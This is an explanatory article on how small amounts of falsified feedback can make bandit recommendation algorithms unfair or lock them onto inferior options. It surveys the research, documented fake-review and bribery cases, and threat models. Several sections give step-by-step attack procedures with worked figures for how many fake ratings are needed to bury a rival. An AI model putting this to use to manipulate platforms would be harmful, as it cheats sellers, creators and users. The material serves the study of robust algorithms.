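# Covert and destructive attacks on fair bandit algorithms

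## What is a bandit algorithm, and how can it be unfair while losing almost no reward?

A bandit algorithm is a program that repeatedly chooses among options without knowing in advance how good they are, and learns from the results. Websites use them to pick headlines, advertisements and products. Often the options are people or businesses, such as sellers on a marketplace or creators on a video platform, whose income depends on how often the program picks them. Researchers have therefore designed fair bandit algorithms, which may favour one option over another only if it is really better.

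A fair algorithm learns which option is better from feedback such as clicks, ratings and watch time, which people can falsify. Zhang and Wang (2026) proved in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* that falsifying a small amount of this feedback can make a fair algorithm treat equally good options very unequally for as long as it runs, in some cases with little change in the reward the operator collects. Their result builds on the fact that, even without tampering, an algorithm can earn close to the highest possible reward while dividing attention very unevenly.

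### How the algorithm chooses and what it sees

The name "bandit" comes from gambling. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look identical but pay out differently, which is why each option is called an *arm*. The earliest work on the problem, from 1933, concerned medical trials, where a doctor wants to learn which drug works while giving the worse drug to as few patients as possible.

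On a video platform the arms can be creators. Each time a viewer opens the app, one round takes place:

1. The platform observes the *context*, meaning whatever it knows before choosing: the viewer's profile, viewing history and activity in the current session.
2. The algorithm chooses one arm, that is, one creator whose video the viewer will see.
3. The viewer responds, and the algorithm records a *reward*, such as the time watched or a like, and updates its estimates.

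Rewards are noisy. In the model that Zhang and Wang use, the reward from arm k in round t is

$$y_t = f_k(x_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

where x_t is the context, f_k(x_t) is the arm's true average reward in that context, and ε_t is random noise. Suppose that viewers of a certain kind finish a creator's videos 30% of the time, and that the reward is 1 for a finished video and 0 otherwise. The true average is then 0.3, but the algorithm never sees 0.3. It sees a 1 (noise of +0.7) or a 0 (noise of −0.3), and only many such observations together reveal the average.

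The algorithm also sees a reward only for the arm it chose. Slivkins contrasts this *bandit feedback* with what an investor sees, who buys one stock in the morning and can read in the evening how all the others did. A platform that shows a viewer one creator's video does not find out how the same viewer would have liked another's. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that nobody can directly assess the quality of an action that is not played. A creator with few views therefore has few chances to correct a poor early impression.

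So the algorithm has to *explore*, trying arms it is unsure about, as well as *exploit*, choosing the arm that looks best so far. Two standard methods balance these. The Upper Confidence Bound method (UCB) adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and picks the arm with the highest total. In the common version the bonus is √(2 log t / N), where t is the round and N is the number of times the algorithm has tried the arm. After 10,000 rounds, an arm with 100 trials gets a bonus of about 0.43 and an arm with 5,000 trials gets about 0.06, so the arm with fewer trials has a good chance of another try. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over the plausible values of each arm's average reward, draws one number at random from each distribution, and picks the arm with the largest draw. An arm with few trials has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces a high draw.

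In *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits*, Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a Google system that uses Thompson sampling to choose thumbnails for billions of short videos. The arms are a few still frames from one video, and the reward is 1 if the viewer watches and 0 if the viewer skips. They preferred Thompson sampling to UCB because feedback arrives late. Until new results come in, UCB would give every simultaneous viewer the same frame, while Thompson sampling's random draws keep the choices varied. Nobody is harmed in this system when one frame is chosen less than another. But if the arms were creators, the same procedure would distribute *exposure* among people who depend on it. An arm's exposure is how often, or with what probability, the algorithm chooses it.

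### Regret, and how fast it grows

The usual yardstick for a bandit algorithm is *regret*: the expected reward it loses, over all rounds, compared with always choosing the best arm for the context. If π_t stands for the arm chosen in round t, and T for the total number of rounds (the *horizon*), then

$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_{k} f_k(x_t) - f_{\pi_t}(x_t)\right)\right]$$

Each term is the gap between the best available average and the average of the chosen arm. The formula uses true averages, so a viewer's bad mood doesn't add to regret.

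Theorists care mostly about how regret grows with the horizon T, which they describe using asymptotic notation. Regret is O(√T) if it is at most some constant times √T, and Ω(√T) if it is at least some positive constant times √T. A tilde, as in Õ(√T), means that the upper bound also leaves out factors that are powers of log T, so a quantity that is Õ(1) grows no faster than a power of log T, or *polylogarithmically*. The table gives the size of some common growth rates, using natural logarithms and setting every hidden constant to 1.

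| Growth | At 1,000,000 rounds | Average per round | At 2,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| log T | 14 | 0.000014 | 14.5 |
| (log T)² | 191 | 0.00019 | 211 |
| √T | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,414 |
| T | 1,000,000 | 1 | 2,000,000 |

In every row but the last, the algorithm learns, meaning that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go by. The last row is *linear regret*, where the algorithm still loses as much per round after a million rounds as it did near the start.

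The order of an algorithm's regret omits constant factors, so two algorithms can have regret of the same order even if one loses five times as much reward as the other. Polylogarithmic regret is also only sure to be small relative to the horizon T when T is very large. At a million rounds, (log T)² is 191, but (log T)⁵ is about 503,000, or half the horizon.

*A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Kalvit and Zeevi, 2021) reviews the standard results on how low regret can go in bandits without contexts. If the best arm leads the next best by a fixed margin, good algorithms keep regret to the order of log T. If the margin may be arbitrarily small, no algorithm can guarantee better than the order of √T, because telling apart two arms whose averages differ by Δ takes roughly 1/Δ² observations. The hardest case is a margin of about 1/√T, or 0.001 at a million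 rounds, which the algorithm can barely detect in the time it has. With a smaller margin, the arms are even harder to tell apart, but regret falls because each wrong choice loses so little reward.

### Merit and fairness

For an individual creator, a wrong choice between near-equals can cost a great deal. This is the reason for adding a fairness rule. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, proposed judging an arm by its expected reward in the given context, which Zhang and Wang call its *merit*, and forbidding the algorithm to prefer an arm of lower merit. Zhang and Wang adapt the rule as follows. An algorithm is (1 − δ)-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all rounds t, all contexts x and all pairs of arms i and j,

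$$P(\pi_t = i \mid x_t = x,\ \text{history}) > P(\pi_t = j \mid x_t = x,\ \text{history}) \quad \text{only if} \quad f_i(x) > f_j(x)$$

The algorithm may give one arm a higher chance than another only if the first arm's merit is strictly higher, so two arms of equal merit must have equal chances. The condition is *uniform*, meaning that it covers every context that could occur, including rare kinds of viewer. The 2016 version covered only the contexts that actually occurred. A single violation in a single round breaks the condition. The permitted failure probability δ is tiny; for Zhang and Wang's linear-reward algorithm, it is 1/T, or one in a million over a million rounds.

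The rule protects arms. It compares two creators for the same viewer but never compares viewers with each other, so a platform could satisfy it while serving older viewers much worse recommendations than younger ones. Joseph and colleagues had in mind loan applicants from different populations, with each population as an arm. In that case, the rule does protect members of a group from being passed over for less qualified applicants. In Zhang and Wang's setting, it protects the suppliers.

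The rule also considers only which creator is better, not how much better. Once the evidence shows that one creator is even slightly better, that creator may receive every view. Other definitions are stricter, such as the one in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* (2021), which requires exposure to be proportional to merit. The paper reports that standard versions of UCB and Thompson sampling failed this requirement on one dataset, where after 2,000,000 rounds they gave virtually all exposure to one arm although another had only slightly lower merit.

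Joseph and colleagues showed that obeying the order rule reduces reward when the algorithm has to learn the arms' merits. An operator who already knew the merits could maximise reward and obey the rule at once, by always choosing the best arm and drawing lots among ties. A learning algorithm must give two arms the same chance until it has good evidence that one is better. It usually does this by *chaining*, which means grouping arms linked by a sequence of estimates too close to tell apart and treating the group equally. They proved that with k arms and no contexts, an ordinary algorithm starts to do well after a number of rounds proportional to k, while any fair algorithm can be forced to keep losing reward at a constant rate for a number of rounds proportional to k³.

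### Unfairness that costs no reward

Suppose an algorithm divides 10,000 views between two creators of equal merit. A fair algorithm would give each creator a 50% chance at every view, so each would end up with about 5,000, give or take a hundred. If the algorithm instead gives one creator 9,000 views and the other 1,000, the regret is still zero, because each view brings the same expected reward whoever gets it.

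The loss can be tiny even when one creator is better than the other. Suppose viewers finish 300 of every 1,000 videos from one creator and 301 of every 1,000 from the other, a difference of 0.001 per view. If the algorithm gives all 10,000 views to the worse creator, the better one gets nothing, but the platform's expected loss is only 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 finished videos out of about 3,000, or a third of one percent. By the 1/Δ² rule, it would also take roughly a million observations to tell which creator is better.

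Ordinary algorithms produce splits like these with no attacker present. Kalvit and Zeevi ran 20,000 simulations of 10,000 pulls each on two identical arms. The split clustered around half and half under UCB, but under Thompson sampling it could fall almost anywhere, even with nearly all the pulls going to one arm. They also proved that if both arms give a reward every time, the number of pulls Thompson sampling gives the first arm is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to the total, so about one run in five ends with a split of 90 to 10 or worse.

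When both arms always pay out, Thompson sampling picks the first arm with probability (n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2) after n₁ pulls of the first arm and n₂ pulls of the second. If the first arm leads by nine pulls to one, its chance of the next pull is 10/12, or 83%. The arm with more pulls has more recorded successes, so an early lead that arose by chance makes further pulls of that arm more likely. If neither arm ever pays out, the arm with more pulls has more recorded failures, so the algorithm favors the other arm and the split evens out.

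The same problem occurs with more realistic rewards. In *Stable Thompson Sampling*, Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025) gave two equal arms normally distributed rewards and ran Thompson sampling 10,000 times for 10,000 pulls each. The first arm's share of pulls again looked evenly spread between 0 and 1. They note that regret bounds give no information about this imbalance, because every algorithm has zero regret when the arms are equal. Han (2026) proved in *Thompson sampling* that when several arms tie for best, their shares stay random however long the algorithm runs, whereas a single best arm ends up with nearly all the pulls. Halder and colleagues avoided the imbalance by widening the distributions from which the algorithm draws, using a slowly growing factor. They proved that the shares of two tied arms then settle at one half each, with regret larger by at most about that factor. An operator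 who watched only regret would have no reason to make this change when the arms tie.

A fair algorithm of the kind Zhang and Wang study would not favour a creator because of a lucky start. It treats creators equally until it has evidence for doing otherwise, though that evidence consists of recorded rewards.

### Tampering with the rewards

Zhang and Wang model an attacker by adding one term to the reward. The algorithm now records

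$$\tilde{y}_t = f_k(x_t) + c_t + \varepsilon_t$$

which is the true average, plus the attacker's change c_t, plus noise. The attacker may change a reward upwards, downwards or not at all, subject to a cap on the sum of the absolute changes over all rounds:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} |c_t| \le C$$

The cap C is the *corruption budget*. If a like counts as 1 and its absence as 0, an attacker who erases 40 likes and fakes 10 uses 50 of this budget, because changes in opposite directions do not cancel out. Regret is still calculated from the true averages, so false feedback affects it only by changing the algorithm's choices.

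The budgets in Zhang and Wang's attacks are Õ(1), meaning polylogarithmic in the horizon, so the share of feedback the attacker must falsify shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. The number of fake likes needed on a real platform can't be calculated from the theorem, because the Õ notation omits the constants and the power of the logarithm.

A fair algorithm may slip now and then without anyone having much cause to complain, so Zhang and Wang needed a term for unfairness that is both large and lasting. They call an algorithm *persistently unfair* if there are fixed positive numbers c₁ and c₂, and an initial period of Õ(1) rounds, such that in any later round, with probability at least c₂, some pair of arms i and j satisfies

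$$f_i(x_t) \ge f_j(x_t) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\pi_t = i) < P(\pi_t = j) - c_1$$

where the probabilities take account of what has happened so far. Arm i is at least as good as arm j for the current viewer, and yet its chance of selection is lower by more than c₁. Since c₁ is fixed, the small discrepancies that fade as an algorithm learns do not count. Since c₂ is fixed, the violations cannot become rare.

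Suppose two creators tie for one viewer in five, and for those viewers the platform picks one creator 90% of the time and the other 10%. The gap in probability is 0.8, so the platform meets the definition with c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 0.2. Over a million rounds, it makes about 200,000 unfair choices, none of which adds to regret.

In a *covert attack*, the attacker uses a small budget to make the algorithm persistently unfair without raising the order of its regret. In a *destructive attack*, which the revised paper calls "catastrophic", the attacker makes the algorithm persistently unfair and causes linear regret, so the platform keeps losing reward at a steady rate.

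## What can insiders and outsiders see and change?

Zhang and Wang prove their theorems for an attacker who has powers that a seller with a few fake accounts lacks. How much the covert and destructive attacks threaten a real platform depends on which of those powers an attacker needs and who could have them.

### Four ways in which attackers differ

A *threat model* is a list of assumptions about what an attacker can do. Threat models for bandit algorithms differ in what the attacker knows, when they act, what they can alter, and how researchers measure the attacker's effort.

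Zhang and Wang assume an attacker with nearly complete knowledge. The attacker knows every arm's true average reward in every context, which the operator is still trying to learn. The attacker also has to know which algorithm the operator runs, because each of their theorems concerns a particular algorithm.

Zhang and Wang's attacker sees the viewer's context and the chosen arm before deciding how to change the reward. Suppose a fair algorithm picks between two creators at random, with equal odds, and the attacker wants to spoil only the first one's results. Because the attacker acts after the draw, they can leave alone the half of the rounds that go to the second creator. An attacker who had to commit to one change before the draw would spoil the second creator's results as often as the first's.

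Zhang and Wang let the attacker change only the reward of the chosen arm. Other researchers let the attacker change the context before the learner sees it, replace the learner's chosen arm with a different one before it reaches the user, or change the program that calculates the reward. Telikani and Gandomi (2026) point out in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* that the data packets between a learner and a user carry both rewards and actions, so someone who can intercept the packets can change either.

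Zhang and Wang measure the attacker's effort by the corruption budget C. They put no separate limit on a single change, so the attacker could use the whole budget in one round. Other papers count the attacked rounds or measure the size of a change to a model's weights. A budget that is small by one of these measures can be very large by another.

Zhang and Wang assume an attacker who knows everything, which they describe as a worst-case benchmark common in research on robust learning. This assumption suits their protective results better than their attacks. An algorithm that stays fair against such an attacker also stays fair against one who knows less and makes the same kind of changes within the same budget. But a successful attack by an all-knowing attacker does not prove that a less informed one could do the same.

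### Who is an insider?

In the February 2026 version (v1) of their paper, Zhang and Wang attribute covert attacks to "insiders (e.g., competing sellers)", who want exposure for themselves, and destructive attacks, which aim to make the system collapse, to "outside adversaries". They don't formally define either term, and the distinction concerns motive and place in the market more than access.

Access is more useful for judging who could carry out an attack. Here, an insider is someone with access to the operator's data or systems, such as an employee or an intruder, and an outsider is someone who can act only as a user or participant. A competing seller is therefore an outsider, unless someone at the platform helps.

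The attacker in the theorems most resembles a well-informed insider who can read each round as it happens and edit the reward before the learner records it. Even such an insider would know less than the attacker in the theorems. An employee can only estimate a creator's merit from the noisy rewards in the operator's logs, and the logs contain very little data on a new creator or a rare kind of viewer.

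### What fake accounts can do

Outsiders can open accounts and submit their own ratings, clicks or views, within whatever scale the platform allows, but they cannot edit genuine feedback. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) built a threat model on this kind of access in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*. They objected that earlier work let the attacker rewrite genuine feedback in every round, by any amount, but only for the arm the learner had just chosen. Someone promoting a restaurant on a recommendation app cannot rewrite other diners' reviews, but can review any restaurant at any time, whether or not the app has recommended it.

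In their model, the attacker adds a limited number of false records to the learner's history. Each record names an arm and gives a reward within the permitted range. The learner cannot tell it from a genuine one, so it updates the arm's average, adds one to the arm's number of trials and moves its round counter forward. The cost of the attack is

$$C^F(T) = \sum_{i=1}^{N^F} \left| r_i^F - \mu_{a_i^F} \right|$$

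where N^F is the number of fake records, r_i^F is the reward in the i-th one, and μ is the true average of the arm it names. A fake one-star review of a restaurant whose true average is 4.2 stars costs 3.2. The attack succeeds if the learner chooses the attacker's preferred arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds, at a total cost that is also a vanishing share of the horizon.

Against a UCB learner, the attack on each rival arm goes as follows:

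1. The attacker waits until the rival has had about (log T)/δ₀² genuine trials, where δ₀ is a number that the attacker sets in advance.
2. The attacker calculates a level safely below the preferred arm's recorded average.
3. The attacker submits enough of the lowest possible ratings to drag the rival's recorded average down to that level.

If the rival has N trials with an average of m, the lowest rating is a, and the level to reach is ℓ, the third step takes

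$$n = \frac{m - \ell}{\ell - a} \cdot N$$

fake ratings. Suppose 100 viewers have tried a creator's videos and 60 finished them. Lowering the recorded finish rate from 60% to 20% takes (0.6 − 0.2)/0.2 × 100 = 200 fake views that end early. If 60% is also the true rate, these cost 200 × 0.6 = 120.

The damage lasts because the learner stops trying the rival. A neglected arm's bonus grows only as √(log t), so it may take enormously many rounds to offset a lowered average. Zeng and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a learner that has tried a rival N times does not try it again before about round exp(Nδ₀²). With the waiting time in step 1, that round is the end of the horizon.

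A rating scale limits the attacker because the level in step 2 lies more than 3σδ₀ below the preferred arm's recorded average, where σ measures the noise, and must still be above the lowest rating. With σ at 0.5, its maximum for rewards of 0 and 1, and δ₀ = 0.1, the level lies at least 0.15 below that average. Over a million rounds, the attacker then has to wait for about 1,400 genuine trials of each rival. A larger δ₀ would shorten the wait but push the level further down. Zeng and colleagues state an attack cost of order √(log T) for a δ₀ that grows with √(log T), but a fixed rating scale rules out that growth when the horizon is long. With a fixed δ₀, their bound is of order log T, which is still polylogarithmic.

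They also considered an attacker who can add only a few records at a time and must pause between batches, since many bad reviews at once might be detected. In a simulation with ten arms, 100,000 rounds and rewards based on real film ratings, they limited each batch to five fake records. After an early period of exploration, the UCB learner chose the preferred arm in nearly every round.

In Zeng and colleagues' analysis, the attacker's preferred arm is the worst one, so a successful attack causes linear regret whenever that arm is worse by a fixed margin. The learners were ordinary UCB and Thompson sampling, without contexts, fairness rules or defences. They name the lack of contexts and defences as a limitation.

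The attacker needs to know the learner's current average and number of trials for each arm, but not any arm's merit. On a review site, anyone can see a restaurant's average rating and number of reviews. A creator on a video platform would find it much harder to learn how long viewers watch a rival's videos, so an attack there may need an insider's help.

A fake account only partly fits Zhang and Wang's model. When its owner opens the app, receives a video and pretends to dislike it, they have seen the context and the chosen arm and have falsified the reward, as the model allows. But the owner also invented the viewer's profile, whereas Zhang and Wang assume that contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Their reward equation also does not include reviews of arms that the learner did not choose. Their guarantees for protected algorithms therefore do not automatically cover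 fake accounts, even if the owner knows very little.

### Changing what the learner sees

An attacker can also mislead a learner without changing any rewards. Telikani and Gandomi's AdvBandit attack targets learners that use a neural network to predict each arm's reward from its context. The attacker intercepts the true contexts between the environment and the learner and alters them slightly. The attacker sees which arm the learner chooses, but not the rewards or the learner's internal settings.

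To make up for this, AdvBandit builds an imitation of the learner. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to fit a reward function that would explain the learner's choices in a recent window of contexts. It refits this function periodically because the real learner keeps changing. When the imitation predicts that an attack would probably work, do real damage and attract little notice, AdvBandit calculates a small shift in the contexts that should make the apparently worst arm look best. A second bandit algorithm, run by the attacker, adjusts the balance between effect and concealment.

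Telikani and Gandomi tested the attack over 5,000 rounds on three real datasets. On data from the review site Yelp, 78.8% of attacks succeeded against NeuralUCB, a standard learner of this type, and 53.4% succeeded against R-NeuralUCB, a version built to resist corrupted data.

They also derived a lower bound on the learner's regret, consisting of a term proportional to the number of attacked rounds minus several error terms. One error term is of order √(T log T), or about 206 at 5,000 rounds if the hidden constant is 1. Their standard experiment has 200 attacked rounds, which can add at most 200 to the bound when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound may not guarantee any regret at that scale.

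The bound also counts only attacks in which the best arm's true lead over the target exceeds 2L_hε, where ε is the largest permitted shift and L_h limits how fast rewards can change with the context. With a lead that large, no permitted shift can reverse the order of the two arms if the learner's estimates are accurate, so these attacks can work only through the learner's errors. The experiments are therefore better evidence for AdvBandit than the theorem is.

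An attacker needs insider access or control of the network to rewrite every context in transit. An outsider could rewrite only a small part of them. For example, a seller can reword a listing, and the owner of a fake account can invent its viewing history, but neither can change how the platform describes a rival or a genuine viewer.

### Changing how the reward is calculated

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) studies an attacker who acts before the learner makes its first choice. Developers sometimes use a bandit algorithm to find the best of several image generators without testing each one exhaustively. Each generator is an arm, and the reward comes from a *reward model*, a program that scores images. To save money, developers may run the comparison offline, on a stored log of images. The attacker has a copy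 of the log but cannot edit it, and changes the reward model's weights instead.

The stored log makes the attack possible because it fixes which image each generator will supply next. UCB makes no random choices, so the attacker can calculate the entire run in advance. If the reward model is linear, requiring a particular arm to outscore a rival in a given round gives a linear inequality in the weight changes. The attacker writes one inequality for every rival in every round and solves for the smallest change that satisfies them all.

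To dictate the whole run, the attacker must satisfy (T − K)(K − 1) inequalities, where T is the number of rounds and K is the number of arms. With 100 rounds and three arms, that is 194 inequalities. Hosseini and colleagues proved that a solution exists with probability 1 if the data have more dimensions than there are inequalities, as image data easily can. Under stronger assumptions, they also proved an upper bound on the size of the change needed. This bound shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of dimensions.

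In a test with five image generators and two publicly available reward models, the attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time for about four prompts in five. In a separate test, random changes to the weights achieved almost nothing. Shuffling part of the log before the run made the attack much less successful, because the attacker no longer knew the order of the images. A live video platform has no such log, since the next viewer has not yet responded, so the method does not transfer there directly.

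Their results also show that the same attack can look small or large depending on how effort is measured. With 1,000 rounds and 1,000 dimensions, a weight change of length 0.3 was enough to defeat Fast–Slow, an algorithm designed to tolerate a certain amount of corrupted reward. If the data vary by one unit in every direction, as in the theorem on the size of the change, and the change is unrelated to the particular images in the log, it moves each reward by about 0.24 on average. A change that looks tiny in the weights would therefore use a corruption budget of about 240 over the 1,000 rounds.

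### Two documented cases

Insiders have helped sellers manipulate Amazon's marketplace. In September 2020, a grand jury in Seattle indicted six people over bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees*, the defendants were consultants to sellers and paid bribes of more than $100,000. The indictment alleged that the bribed staff passed on information about rivals' revenues and suppliers and suspended rivals' accounts. The staff also allegedly disclosed information about Amazon's internal algorithms, which let the consultants flood rivals' listings with fake negative reviews.

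Two of the consultants pleaded guilty in 2022. They admitted conspiring to pay bribes for purposes including manipulating customer reviews and attacking other sellers' listings, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Two New Yorkers plead guilty in scheme to bribe Amazon employees*. Of the five defendants based in the United States, three received prison sentences of 10 to 20 months and two received probation with home confinement, according to the IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023). The sixth defendant, in India, was still a fugitive.

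According to the prosecutors, the insiders mostly supplied knowledge, while the false reviews came from outside. That is closer to fake data injection with inside information than to editing stored rewards. The bribed staff could also suspend a rival's account, a power that none of the threat models above includes. A suspended seller gets no exposure, so an insider who can arrange a suspension has little need to deceive a learning algorithm.

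The outsider case comes from Singapore, where the competition regulator announced action on September 30, 2026 against a fake-review provider and 45 of the businesses that had paid for its service. The Straits Times' *Competition watchdog takes action against fake review provider, 45 businesses* reported that the provider had served about 100 businesses on Google, Facebook, Tripadvisor and other sites. It used generative AI to vary the style of the reviews and recruited people through Telegram to post them. The 45 businesses admitted buying reviews and agreed to remove them and apologise publicly. The regulator was still investigating two businesses that had refused its terms, according to The Legal 500's *Singapore’s Watchdog Takes Action Against Fake Review Provider And 45 Businesses* (2026).

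Customers could buy packages of reviews that went up at intervals, much like the small batches that Zeng and colleagues simulated. They could also use an online calculator to find out how many five-star reviews they needed to reach a chosen Google rating. The arithmetic is the same as in the formula for n, with the top of the scale in place of the bottom, and it starts from the review count and average rating, which are both public. A restaurant with 100 reviews averaging 3.8 stars needs (4.5 − 3.8)/(5 − 4.5) × 100 = 140 five-star reviews to reach 4.5.

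The published accounts of both cases describe bribery and false reviews. They do not identify a bandit algorithm that learned from those reviews, and they give no measurements of regret or of exposure among equally good sellers. Neither case therefore shows a bandit attack of the kind that Zhang and Wang proved possible. They do show that people will pay for false feedback, and that some will pay for inside knowledge of how a platform uses it.

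### What an outsider's ignorance would cost

The covert attack depends on finding viewers for whom two arms have equal merit, which an outsider would struggle to do. By the 1/Δ² rule, checking that two creators' finish rates differ by no more than 0.05 takes on the order of 400 genuine responses per creator, or 10,000 for a tolerance of 0.01. The outsider would need that many for each kind of viewer, but public ratings usually combine all viewers. Fake accounts wouldn't help, because their responses are invented.

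An attack can fail if the attacker guesses wrong about two creators' finish rates. Suppose the attacker targets one viewer in five and gets the platform to show them one creator 90% of the time. If that creator's finish rate is really 0.05 lower than the other's, the platform loses 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.009 finished videos per round, or 9,000 over a million rounds. Regret then grows linearly, so the attack is no longer covert. If the favoured creator is the better one, merit justifies the platform's preference, and the attack causes no unfairness among those viewers.

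Ignorance hinders a destructive attack much less. The attacker needs to know only that one arm is clearly better than another, which may be common knowledge, and can allow for uncertainty by submitting extra ratings. If 100 viewers have tried a creator and an outsider knows only that the recorded finish rate is between 50% and 70%, lowering it to 20% takes between 150 and 250 fake unfinished views. Submitting 250 would always be enough and would waste at most 100.

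The table applies this to a video platform where an insider can read the operator's logs and edit rewards as they arrive, and an outsider has only fake accounts.

| Step | Insider | Outsider | Cost to the outsider of not knowing merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find viewers for whom two creators tie | Approximately, from logs | By guesswork | High: a wrong guess can cause visible losses or no unfairness |
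| Find viewers for whom one creator clearly leads | Yes, given enough data | Often, from reputation | Low: only the order and a clear gap matter |
| See the context and the chosen creator | In every round | Only in the fake accounts' own sessions | None |
| Change a genuine viewer's reward | Yes | No, but can outweigh it with false feedback | Extra fake views as a safety margin |
| Act while the learner has little data | Yes | Only if the launch is public or the creator is new | None |
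| Check whether the attack has worked | Yes, from selection probabilities | Roughly, from public view counts | May mistake a deserved lead for success |

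## How can a small budget lock a learner into a bad policy?

Researchers knew how to mislead ordinary bandit algorithms years before Zhang and Wang attacked fair ones. In most of that work, as in Zeng and colleagues' fake-data attack, the attacker tries to lock the learner onto an inferior *target arm*, which causes linear regret if the target is worse than the best arm by a fixed margin. A small budget can be enough because a learner that has come to prefer the target rarely tries the other arms, and the attacker has to falsify a reward only when it does.

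### Making the target arm look best

The simplest version is the *oracle attack*, which Jun, Li and colleagues (2018) used as a benchmark in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*. The attacker knows every arm's true average and stands between the users and the learner. When the learner chooses the target, the attacker leaves the reward alone. When it chooses another arm i, the attacker subtracts

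$$\Delta_i^{\epsilon} = \max\{\mu_i - \mu_K + \epsilon,\ 0\}$$

where μ_i is the true average of arm i, μ_K is that of the target, and ε is a positive number that the attacker sets. Every rival's recorded rewards then average at least ε less than the target's.

The total cost is of order log T, for the following reason:

1. The learner faces what looks like an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm by at least ε.
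2. A good algorithm's regret in such a problem is of order log T. Each choice of a rival adds at least ε to this regret, so the learner makes at most on the order of (log T)/ε such choices.
3. The attacker pays only in those rounds. Their number times the amount subtracted is again of order log T.

A learner with a weaker regret guarantee might try the competing arms more often, and the attacker would have to use some of its budget each time. A strong regret guarantee, which makes an algorithm attractive to operators, therefore also reduces the budget an attacker needs.

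Suppose viewers finish 60% of one creator's videos and 40% of the target's, and the platform runs UCB with the bonus √(2 log t / N). The attacker lowers the better creator's rewards until their average is ε below the target's. The learner keeps trying the better creator until that creator's bonus has fallen to about ε, which takes roughly 2(log T)/ε² trials. Over a million rounds, ε = 0.05 requires about 11,000 trials, and the attacker lowers the reward by an average of 0.25 in each, for a total of about 2,800. With ε = 0.3, the attacker lowers the reward by an average of 0.5 in only about 310 trials, for a total of about 150. Making larger changes to fewer rewards therefore uses less of the attacker's budget. In both cases, the platform loses 0.2 finished videos in nearly every round, or about 200,000 in total.

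Raising the target's rewards would also work, but it would take a much larger budget. The attacker would have to alter the reward every time the learner chose the target, which happens in almost every round after a successful attack, so the total alteration would grow in proportion to T.

Jun and colleagues considered the oracle attack impractical because an attacker almost never knows the true average rewards. The attacker can instead subtract the same constant A from every rival's rewards. They showed that this succeeds if A exceeds the largest lead that any rival has over the target. If A is smaller, some rival still looks better than the target, and the learner settles on that rival instead.

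Their main result was an attack that needs no knowledge of the averages. Each time a UCB learner tries a rival, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep the rival's recorded average below the target's. The margin is a chosen amount Δ₀ plus an allowance for sampling error. Jun and colleagues proved that, with high probability, each rival then gets at most

$$2 + \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log t$$

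trials by round t, where σ measures the noise. If Δ₀ equals σ, that is about 126 trials in a million rounds. The attack's total cost is also of order log T, apart from smaller factors. They obtained a similar cost against *ε-greedy*, a simple algorithm that picks an arm at random with a small probability and otherwise picks the arm with the highest recorded average.

### How little an attack can cost

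To lock UCB onto a target arm, an attacker needs a budget of only order √(log T) per rival arm, which is less than log T. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) analyses a version of UCB whose bonus is 3σ√(log T / N), where N is the number of times an arm has been tried. The bonus is therefore largest when an arm has been tried once. An attacker who knows the horizon T can wait for each rival's first trial and lower the reward so far that even this bonus cannot lift the rival above the target. With high probability, the learner never tries the rival again.

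Zuo also designed an attack for an unknown horizon. Each time the learner tries a rival arm again, the attacker pushes that arm's recorded average down by a margin 10% larger than the last. The learner tries the rival only on the order of log log T times, and the total budget needed is still close to √(log T). Zuo proved that no attack on UCB can do much better.

Zuo proved that an attacker against ε-greedy, by contrast, needs a budget on the order of log T when the exploration probability falls as 1/t. The learner tries every arm at random about log T times regardless of the recorded rewards, and the attacker has to offset the genuine results of those trials. Zuo concluded that UCB may be the easiest of the well-known algorithms to exploit, since the attacker can keep it from exploring.

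The attack that needs the smallest budget relies on a very large change to a single reward. With σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the bonus after one trial is about 5.6. If a finished video counts as 1 and an unfinished one as 0, the attacker can't record a reward of −5 and has to falsify many rewards instead of one.

### An attack that stops early

Jun and colleagues' attacker stays on watch for the whole run. Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied one who tampers only at the start, keeps every reward between 0 and 1, and cannot see which arm the learner has chosen. Their attack has three phases:

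1. For C₁ rounds, the attacker sets every arm's reward to 0. All arms look equally bad, so the learner keeps trying all of them and collects plenty of bad results for the best one.
2. For C₂ rounds, the attacker sets the target's reward to 1 and every other arm's to 0.
3. The attacker stops.

One test used two arms with true average rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 over 50,000 rounds, with the second arm as the target. Against UCB, 100 rounds of tampering, 34 in the first phase and 66 in the second, were enough to make the learner almost never choose the better arm again. It therefore lost about 0.1 in reward per round, or about 5,000 in all.

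In this version of UCB, an arm's score is its recorded average plus √(log T / N). If the better arm gets half of the first 34 rounds, it has 17 trials with a recorded average of 0, so its score is √(10.8/17), or just under 0.80. The target's score falls towards its true average of 0.8 but stays slightly above 0.8 because its bonus never reaches zero. The bonus depends on the horizon T, not the current round, so the better arm's score cannot rise while the learner does not choose it.

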